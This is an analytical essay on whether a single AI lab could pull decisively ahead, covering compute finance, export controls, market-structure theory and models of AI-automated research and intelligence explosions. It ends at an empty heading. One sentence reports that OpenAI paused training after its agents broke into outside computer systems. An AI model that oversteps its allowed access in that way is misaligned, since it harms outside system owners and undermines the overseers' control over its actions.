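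Staying several months behind the frontier costs much less than leading it. Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in a year, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent, and by October 2026 Z.ai's best model was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Serving users costs a lot too, but customers pay for it. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* cites leaked accounts that show revenue of $13.1 billion and a cost of $7.5 billion to deliver the product, mostly for running models. Sales and marketing cost another $5.7 billion, and research and development cost $19.2 billion. Without the research needed for its next model, OpenAI's operating loss would have been under $2 billion.

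Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects to reach the "low double digits" in 2027. At that price, ten more gigawatts would cost whoever builds them about $380 billion up front.

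OpenAI and Anthropic avoid most of that bill by renting. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal. A company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion from investors, buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt. Developers raised another $15.2 billion for the buildings in a similar way, with Google guaranteeing the rent.

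When Anthropic announced this programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. A lab can therefore get far more computing power than its current revenue could buy if lenders believe in its future revenue or a richer company vouches for it.

### Who can pay at the end of 2026

Five American labs have access to computing on this scale. The table gives median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. The estimates cover the chips each lab used for research, training and serving customers, regardless of who owned them.

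| Lab | Compute in December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Investors and customers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Alphabet's advertising and cloud business |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Customers, shareholders and lenders |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Meta's advertising business |
| xAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX, which also rents chips to rivals |

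Anthropic comes closest to covering its costs from sales. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from accounting changes in the value of its convertible notes.

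Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments is more worrying. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026). It can meet the first year's payments even if sales disappoint, but later payments depend on its revenue continuing to grow.

Anthropic has since gone public, offering 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026) adds that seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares. Several of them will get some of that money back when Anthropic buys their chips.

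OpenAI depends much more on investors than Anthropic does. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), and its operating loss was $10.9 billion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). The two companies count revenue differently, but OpenAI clearly had higher costs and lower sales. Parekh's figure of about $70 billion in annualised revenue assumes rapid growth, because $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year.

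Investors have so far funded OpenAI's losses. The company raised $122 billion in March, enough to cover about 11 quarters of losses at the latest quarter's rate. It is now raising more, though at a lower valuation than it first wanted. It has also postponed its stock market listing until 2027.

Google has the safest position. Its parent, Alphabet, earned $26.2 billion in the third quarter but spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment, more than the $42.3 billion in cash from its operations, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). The shortfall was $9.1 billion, and Alphabet had $265 billion in cash and securities, so it could run a deficit that size every quarter for seven years. Its shares still fell more than 10% in late trading, which suggests that shareholders could turn against the spending before Alphabet runs out of cash.

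Meta can also pay for frontier AI from its advertising revenue. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are expected to spend well over $700 billion in total in 2026, mostly on AI. Meta also uses its chips to choose which posts and advertisements its users see, so its frontier lab gets only some of them. Microsoft and Amazon have enough money to try to build frontier models of their own, but much of their spending goes on chips that other labs rent.

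xAI's funding comes partly from a competitor. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Colossus 1 held about half of xAI's computing power at the end of 2025. The rent helps SpaceX to build more, but it also gives SpaceX an alternative. If xAI's models stay behind, the same chips can earn money by running Anthropic's.

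The top six Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had annual revenue of $105 million and lost $680 million, yet its shares had risen more than 570% since its listing. Moonshot was worth $10 billion in January. Investors will evidently fund Chinese labs that follow the leaders, but the sums are far too small to match the leaders' spending. Larger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba have other businesses to draw on.

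Governments could also pay. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, while Alphabet alone expects to invest about $200 billion this year. A state that wanted its own frontier lab would need a budget closer to that of a large military programme than to a research grant.

### Where export controls bind

For the richest Chinese companies, chips are harder to get than money. The Information reported in September that ByteDance had secured a $30 billion loan. In the United States that would pay for most of a gigawatt data centre, but American export controls keep the best chips from reaching China legally.

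Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, can't fill the gap. Anthropic's policy paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic wants tighter controls, but other evidence also suggests that Huawei will remain far behind. High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and feeds it data, and China can't yet make much of it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, those differences put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's.

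Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one example of the shortage's effects, cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, or 7% of SpaceX's Colossus 2. That is about $79,000 per H100 equivalent, compared with about $50,000 at Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, on Epoch AI's figures. Chinese chips also come with buggy, poorly documented software, so Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training.

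Some chips reach China despite US export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. That amount is valuable to a lab the size of Z.ai but is less than a tenth of the cost of a one-gigawatt site. Allowing more chip sales would give China far more computing power than smuggling does. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The number of Chinese companies that could afford to compete at the frontier therefore depends partly on US export policy.

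### What six months is worth in chips

Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If labs' computing power grows at that rate, the leader has about 1.6 times (2.5^0.5) as much as a lab six months behind on the same curve. A single lab can grow much faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate the leader has twice as much as a lab six months behind.

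At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 2.8 times as much compute as xAI, a gap equal to nearly 14 months of growth at the industry's rate. It had about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic, or five months of growth. Yet a few months later Anthropic had the best model. The compute estimates are uncertain, with DeepMind's ranging from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI.

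A 1.6-fold gap in chips is small because software improves so fast. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, a lab with the same algorithms as the leader and 1.6 times fewer chips needs only about six weeks to reach the leader's current level. The lab would also do research more slowly, by about a fifth in Gan's model, where research speed rises with the square root of compute.

A lab with less compute than OpenAI could match its research compute by serving fewer customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. If OpenAI had 1.6 times as much compute as the other lab, that lab could match it by devoting four fifths of its chips to research. The lab would lose sales, which makes the choice easier for Google than for a company that has to show investors rising revenue.

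For now, a lab can also expand without taking chips from a competitor. The five labs in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing faster than the world total. In an example from Epoch AI, the two start with a combined 20% share and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples. They would use about 80% of it within five years. Well before then, a leader could outbid followers for chips, and followers might find none to rent even if they had the money.

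### Why a bigger market may not hold more labs

AI revenue is growing very quickly, and in most industries a larger market has room for more companies. The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some industries are different. A sunk cost is one that a company can't recover if it leaves the market. In some industries technology fixes the size of this cost, as when every entrant has to build a plant of a certain minimum size. In others, companies choose how much to spend on research or advertising to make customers prefer their product, and Sutton called these costs endogenous.

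If customers spend S a year and N similar firms share the market, each firm in a standard model of competition earns S/N² before fixed costs, because an extra rival takes customers and pushes down prices. If entry costs a fixed amount F, firms enter until S/N² = F, so N = √(S/F). A market of $100 billion with an entry cost of $4 billion has room for five firms. If the market grows to $400 billion and the entry cost stays the same, it has room for ten.

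Now let firms choose their quality, and let its cost rise as quality to the power β. If β is 2, a product twice as good costs four times as much to develop. Better quality wins customers from rivals, and those customers are worth more in a bigger market, so every firm spends more as the market grows. In Sutton's model, raising quality by 1% brings in 1% of 2S(N − 1)²/N³ and costs 1% of βF. Firms raise quality until the two are equal, and entry continues until F = S/N². Putting these conditions together gives

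(N − 1)²/N = β/2.

S no longer appears in the equation, so as the market grows, firms spend more but their number stays the same. With β = 2, N is 2.6, so there is room for two firms. With β = 4 there is room for three, and with β = 10 for six. A steeper cost curve leaves room for more firms because it makes it harder for any firm to improve on its rivals' products by spending more.

The spending side of this theory fits frontier AI well. OpenAI's revenue rose 3.5-fold in 2025, and its research spending rose 2.5-fold. Anthropic was spending $433 million a year on compute in 2023 and now spends at a rate of $40 billion a year, so a newcomer has far more spending to match today.

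The theory predicts a few firms unless β falls to about 1 or lower. At exactly 1, where doubling quality doubles the cost, there is room for two. Below 1, cost rises more slowly than quality, and one firm can outspend everyone else and keep the market. A monopoly therefore requires something like increasing returns to research spending, but nobody has measured β for AI. Benchmarks can't measure it because "quality" here means what customers will pay for. Anthropic's revenue grew about 13-fold over 12 months while its compute costs grew about fourfold, but demand for AI also grew during that period, so these figures don't establish increasing returns.

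Sutton also presented his results as a lower limit on concentration. They give a reason to doubt that 20 frontier labs could survive, but they don't rule out a market with only one. More labs could survive if they served separate groups of customers, with one specialising in programming and another in consumer products. Specialisation helps less when the same general-purpose model can serve both groups.

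A lab that gives up can recover some of its spending. The money it spent on experiments is gone, but its chips can go to someone else, as they did at Colossus 1. Renting lets a new lab start without building anything of its own, but a lab with a long lease still owes rent if it leaves the race.

### If lenders pull back

Analysts disagree about how close the industry is to its financing limits. Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's deals that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. An article by The Information about a panel of cloud executives calls capital the main bottleneck. The executives' companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, are much smaller than Google or Broadcom. Both views may be right, since credit can be plentiful for a lab with rich partners even when it is scarce for everyone else.

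Higher interest rates alone would do little damage. Investors in the Anthropic deal accepted 5.75% on most of the debt Broadcom guarantees and demanded 8.5% on the part it doesn't. Paying 8.5% on all $30 billion of the guaranteed debt would add at most about $0.9 billion a year in interest, roughly 2% of what Anthropic now spends on compute. The danger is that lenders or guarantors refuse to take part on any terms. Broadcom's guarantee would also be worth least if AI demand collapsed, because its own sales would fall and the racks would be hard to resell.

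If that happened, the labs' sources of money would matter more than their position in the rankings. Google and Meta could continue on advertising revenue, but more slowly. Anthropic has cash for its near-term payments but would struggle with the later ones if customers also cut back. OpenAI was level with Anthropic on capability in November, but it would be the most exposed of the large labs because its costs are about twice its revenue. It could stop most research and rely on income from its existing models, but it would then fall behind within months. xAI's future would depend on how long SpaceX was willing to support it, and SpaceX would have less money if Anthropic stopped paying it rent.

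In the long run, though, Sutton's equation implies that a smaller market leads each firm to spend less without changing how many firms the market can support. But labs can't quickly cut back their existing leases, so some could fail before they reduced their spending. A severe shock might reduce the five American labs to two or three. It probably wouldn't leave only one, because Google and Meta don't need outside money to continue.

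A shock could still help one lab pull ahead. If OpenAI gave up its leases, more chips than DeepMind used at the end of 2025 would return to the cloud companies, which would need new tenants. A lab with cash could then more than double its computing power at low prices, a much larger change than the factor of 1.6 that separates two labs six months apart.

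## Whether AI that does AI research widens the lead

A follower with as much money, staff and computing power as the leader can still fall far behind if the leader is first to have AI take over its research. This is the strongest version of the third premise, that a lead compounds.

### The feedback loop

A lab that trains an AI able to do everything its researchers do could run many copies of it at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the chips OpenAI uses to run models could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test, AI systems used about half a million tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of roughly 20 million researchers, while frontier labs employ thousands. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes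 that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

The AI copies look for better software, meaning algorithms, data and training methods. Each improvement lets the lab run more copies on the same chips or train a more capable successor, so a stronger workforce does the next round of research. But researchers find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than improvements get harder to find.

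Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. If instead the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the two researchers finish the second in six weeks and the four researchers finish the third in about five. If the doublings kept getting shorter at that rate, the software would become infinitely efficient eight months after the start. That can't happen, so a limit outside the model would eventually have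 to stop the acceleration.

Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but the workforce is also twice as large, so the pace stays the same. More generally, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and therefore 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If r is 3, each takes 37% less time, so if the first doubling takes 30 days, the next three take about 19, 12 and 7.5. When r is above 1, AI progress accelerates even without new chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion.

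### The evidence on r

No lab has fully automated its research, so all estimates of r come from periods when people did the work. The basic method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Eth and Davidson's roughest example, the median family of algorithms for large datasets improved by 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of 4, though Eth and Davidson don't put much trust in this estimate.

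Image recognition provides better data. Epoch AI's central estimate for it is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Eth and Davidson then raise these numbers to a range of about 1 to 4, because efficiency figures leave out entirely new abilities and some improvements that multiply one another, such as better training combined with faster running. They next lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the supply of chips would be fixed in a software intelligence explosion. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range has 1 in the middle, so the evidence makes an explosion plausible but doesn't show that it would happen.

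Newer estimates are somewhat higher. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, although in two of the three the 90% interval extends below 1. With the average of these estimates, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Software alone currently doubles training efficiency every four and a half months, and starting from that rate, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the Chan paper, so it isn't an independent check on their earlier work.

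If a rival automates its research six months after the leader and copies nothing, then by the same equation the leader's software is 2.7 times as good as the rival's when the rival starts. Eleven months later, when the leader's progress has become ten times faster, its software is about 40 times as good, although the rival is still six months behind.

All these estimates may be too high because the number of chips grew quickly during the years they cover. Researchers may have been finding easy improvements that only became available at each new scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps large training runs much more than small ones. With a fixed supply of chips, there might be fewer such discoveries left to make.

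### Experiments and training runs

Millions of automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Davidson and Tom Houlden's model for Forethought represents research input as L^α × C^(1−α), where L is the researchers' labour, C is the computing power for experiments, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is a half, 100 times as many researchers with the same chips get ten times as much done. The formula assumes that more labour can always make up for fewer experiments, though each further experiment lost takes more labour to replace. If it can't, the additional researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

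Better software also lets a lab run more experiments with the same compute, but only if the experiments stay the same size. Suppose a new algorithm doubles the efficiency of training. The lab can now run twice as many experiments of the old size. But if it also uses the algorithm to build a frontier model with twice the effective compute, and experiments must grow with the frontier to be informative, it can run only as many as before. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and C. Wu in which the need for larger experiments rules out a software intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with the frontier. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute, which suggests that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments.

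If experiments are the bottleneck, chips matter more than the quality of a lab's research AI. A follower with as many chips as the leader would then stay fairly close even with a weaker research AI. A lab with many more chips than its rivals could pull away even without a six-month lead.

Training also takes time, and the longest frontier runs can last three months or more. If every improvement requires a new run of that length, a six-month lead amounts to two generations of models. Even if each generation brought ten times as much effective compute, the leader would be 100 times ahead rather than a million.

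Eth and Davidson think training time would delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, because a lab can use some of its efficiency gains to finish sooner. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could take three weeks and still produce a model with ten times the effective compute. The lab could also keep improving an existing model instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go. Shorter runs also mean less improvement with each generation, at least until efficiency gains are large enough to make up for the lost training time.

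### How much progress could fit into six months

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the size of an explosion as well as its likelihood. Their model starts when a lab can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. It holds the number of chips constant and assumes that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality. The results depend mainly on three inputs:

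- The initial speed-up, which makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- The value of r, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the ceiling, the point at which no further improvement is possible on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden put this at six to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, which they equate with a year of recent AI progress.

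They then ran the model many times with random values from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, AI made at least three years of progress in a year or less, and in about 20% it made at least ten years of progress in that time. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

The 60% estimate depends less on r than it may seem. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to more computing power. If computing power stays constant, software that improves eight times as fast therefore makes overall progress four times as fast. Keeping up that pace for most of a year would produce three years of progress without further acceleration. Ten years of progress in one year would require the feedback loop to stay strong and software to start far from its limits.

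Before the explosion, a six-month lead is worth a factor of 3.2 in effective compute. If progress during the explosion averages three times the earlier pace, the same lead equals a year and a half of earlier progress, or a factor of about 32. At ten times the earlier pace, it equals five years, or a factor of 100,000.

Shorter bursts are worse for the follower. Davidson and Houlden give about a 40% chance that three years of progress would fit into four months or less, and about a 10% chance that ten years would. In either case, a follower six months behind would still be relying on human researchers when the burst ended. The leader would be ahead by its whole gain from the burst, a factor of at least 1,000 in the first case and 10 billion in the second.

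The scenario *AI 2027* describes an explosion near the fast end of this range, with a fictional company called OpenBrain in front and other companies three to nine months behind. Three months is also how long rivals have typically taken to match a leading public model since GPT-4. But the scenario assumes these lags, so it isn't evidence that a real leader would be that far ahead.

Davidson and Houlden calculate that *AI 2027* fits about six years of progress into the eight months between an AI that codes better than any person and one that far surpasses human AI researchers. That averages nine months of progress at the earlier pace every month, and they put the chance of anything faster at roughly 20%. A company three months behind the leading company, OpenBrain, would have about 180 times less effective compute, and a company nine months behind would have several million times less.

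For a six-month lead, the same arithmetic gives a factor of about 32,000. Davidson's factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude, requires 12 years of progress per year, but the scenario averages nine. His figure may be right for the fastest few months, but it is too high for the average. Either factor would be very large. Davidson thought that with a millionfold gap, each of the leader's AI researchers might be ahead of the follower's by about twice the difference between a median expert and a top one.

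Forethought cites two other forecasters, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If they are right, the explosion itself could put the leader at most about ten times ahead, or roughly a year of progress at the recent pace.

### Faster coding and faster progress

The best outside evidence on whether the loop has started is a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR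 was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of it, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also summarises problems with the measure itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow.

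In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, but even if they were accurate, they would be consistent with a doubling of progress. Suppose half the time on a project goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding 100 times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast.

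The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026. In August, though, AI completed only 26% of the company's research and development work with no more than high-level supervision, up from 1% in March.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that AI agents were contributing 3.1 workdays of effort for each workday of human labour in its research organisation. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had more chips to run them on. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

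The company's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Part of the increase since March may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

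People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

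In a survey in the November update, OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. By that rough measure, a lab without such agents would need about 1.4 times as many chips to keep up. A follower six months behind would have older agents, so its disadvantage would be smaller. In late 2026, a better research AI gives a leader a useful but not overwhelming advantage.

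OpenAI also measured its progress on its own version of Epoch AI's index. It has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the whole frontier since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That 17% difference looks much smaller than Anthropic's doubling, but the two are only loosely comparable because METR compared Anthropic with its own past rather than with the frontier.

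Sceptics think that forecasts of full automation rely too heavily on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the length of real research tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI with the predictions of *AI 2027*. He finds that the length of tasks agents can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. Real tasks tend to be less clearly defined than test problems, and mistakes in them are harder to spot. This is good evidence against assuming that a model with high benchmark scores can run a lab on its own. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, since AI can double the pace of research while people still direct it.

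### What the speed-up has done to the lead so far

Anthropic was probably not the only lab to speed up. It made roughly two years of progress in the year to October 2026, so it would have gained about a year on any lab that continued at the old pace. Its best public model was seven months behind the frontier in November 2025, so if the other labs had continued at that pace, it should have ended up about five months ahead. But in late November 2026, its best public model was level with OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index.

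Two explanations are likely, and both may be true. OpenAI was also using AI heavily in its research, so it probably sped up too. And some of Anthropic's gains are in models the public hasn't seen. METR's calculation includes three unreleased models, and without the newest ones the estimated speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.7. The public record therefore shows that AI-assisted research can help a lab catch up or move slightly ahead, but doesn't yet show that it can keep the lab there.

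Anthropic evidently believes its methods for speeding up research are worth protecting. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions partly by saying that the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If the methods stay secret, rivals have to find their own way to automate research, and the leader may keep its advantage for longer.

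A doubled pace also makes a given lead more valuable. If the whole frontier moves twice as fast, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the earlier pace, or about ten times the effective compute instead of 3.2 times. That is still far below the 1,000-fold or greater gains in the most extreme bursts. Chan and colleagues judge that AI's contribution to research has not reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think the newest systems are probably approaching it.

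Forecasts of when a lab might automate its AI research differ by more than six months. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These dates are too uncertain to show which lab would be first or by how much. A lab slightly behind on general benchmarks could automate its research first if its models were better at the few tasks that still required people.

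### When the follower automates too

The follower's prospects depend on what has happened by the time its own AI can take over its research. The table uses Eth and Davidson's formula to show how long each doubling of software takes in a case where the leader automates its research in month 0 and the follower in month 6. In this case, both have the same fixed supply of chips, neither copies the other, and each takes a month to complete its first doubling.

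| r | Leader's software advantage in month 6 | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 times | The advantage shrinks to about 3 times by month 12 |
| 1 | 64 times | The advantage stays at 64 times |
| 1.2 | About 590 times | The leader nears the ceiling around month 9, the follower around month 15 |
| 3 | The leader is already near the ceiling | The follower gets there around month 9 |

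With r at 0.7, several labs would probably stay competitive. The leader gets a large advantage when it automates, but then its progress slows while the follower gets the same boost. The leader would look dominant if tested in month 6, but the gap would be ordinary by month 12. If r is exactly 1, the advantage stays constant, and 64 times the software equals nearly two years of recent progress. The follower could survive that if customers and investors were patient, but it would be clearly inferior the whole time.

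Above 1, the result depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling. The leader loses its software advantage within about six months of reaching the ceiling, because the other lab reaches it too. Until then, a low ceiling limits the gap. If software could improve only 100-fold after automation, the leader could never be more than about 100 times ahead. Davidson and Houlden's range starts at a million-fold, but they call the distance to the ceiling a "massive remaining uncertainty".

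A follower with more chips could catch up before then. Suppose twice as many chips make research twice as fast, since they can run twice as many AI researchers and experiments. If the explosion takes the leader D months, it takes D/m months for a follower with m times as many chips. The follower starts six months late, so it finishes at the same time as the leader if D − D/m = 6. If the leader's explosion lasts a year, the follower therefore needs twice the leader's chips. If research speed rises only with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, the follower needs four times as many.

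At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as many chips as Anthropic and 2.8 times as many as xAI. In a year-long explosion, a follower with 1.5 times as many chips as the leader could not make up a six-month delay, but one with 2.8 times as many could if speed were proportional to chips. If the explosion lasted only four months, the leader would finish two months before the follower started, so having more chips would not help the follower catch up.

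Even people who expect a six-month lead to be decisive think compute matters. In his exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo imagined a small country that entered an intelligence explosion six months before the United States. He then withdrew the example because the United States would have more than ten times as much computing power, and he thought it would catch up fairly quickly. For the same reason, a leader in AI-driven research would be in a much stronger position if it also had the most chips.

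The leader might also choose to slow down. Davidson and Houlden assume that no lab stops to check its AI systems' research, but OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into outside computer systems. A two-week pause takes only two weeks off a six-month lead, however fast AI is improving, but a pause of several months would let a follower that kept working catch up. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI's parent supported the idea. If all the labs slowed down together, the leader could keep its calendar lead while the capability gap stayed small.

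One lab would be alone at the frontier only if several conditions held. The explosion would have to be short compared with the lead, or r would have to be well above 1. The ceiling would have to be far enough away for the leader to pull ahead. No rival could have many more chips than the leader, and the leader would have to keep both its research AI and its methods to itself. By Davidson and Houlden's numbers, at least three years of progress in four months is a realistic possibility, but ten years of progress in four months is unlikely. Even if these conditions held, the leader would be alone for months rather than years, unless it used that time to stop its rivals from automating their own research.

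## Whether money and customers widen the lead

A lead might also compound while people still do most of the research. A lab with a better model can earn more and buy more chips for the next one. It also gets more users, and its developers learn from those users' work where the model fails. Neither process requires an intelligence explosion, so both could already be helping whichever lab is ahead.

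### The revenue loop and the data loop

Suppose a lab has 10% more effective compute than its rival. Its better model brings in 5% more revenue, which the lab spends on 5% more chips. Those chips raise revenue again, which adds another 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on, until the lab is about 20% ahead and its lead stops growing. The lead grows without limit only if each round adds at least as much as the one before.

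Each round of the revenue loop takes time, because a lab has to win customers and install chips before the extra revenue improves a model. A lab can borrow against future sales to go faster, but so can a rival whose investors still believe in it. OpenAI, for example, matched Anthropic's best public model in November despite heavy losses. The revenue loop can force a follower out only if investors stop paying for the follower's chips.

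The data loop works through feedback. When a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a fault, the tests pass or fail, and the programmer keeps the change or throws it away. An AI developer that can see these results learns which tasks its model gets wrong and can turn them into training problems. With more users, it also sees more rare failures.

Having the most users hasn't been enough to stay ahead. *OpenAI's hype vs Anthropic's strategy* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that more than 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT. Anthropic still took first place the following June. The kind of user may matter more than the number. In a July 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, Anthropic had 32% of the corporate market to OpenAI's 25%, and about twice OpenAI's share in programming. A data loop could explain Anthropic's later strength in coding, but programmers may have chosen Anthropic because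 its models were already better at coding.

Business customers often refuse to let a lab keep their data. Anthropic announced that it would store Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, citing safety reasons. Retool, a software company whose contracts mostly promise to delete all data, never used the model, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026). Anthropic has since given some customers control over the stored data.

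### A simulation of economic dominance

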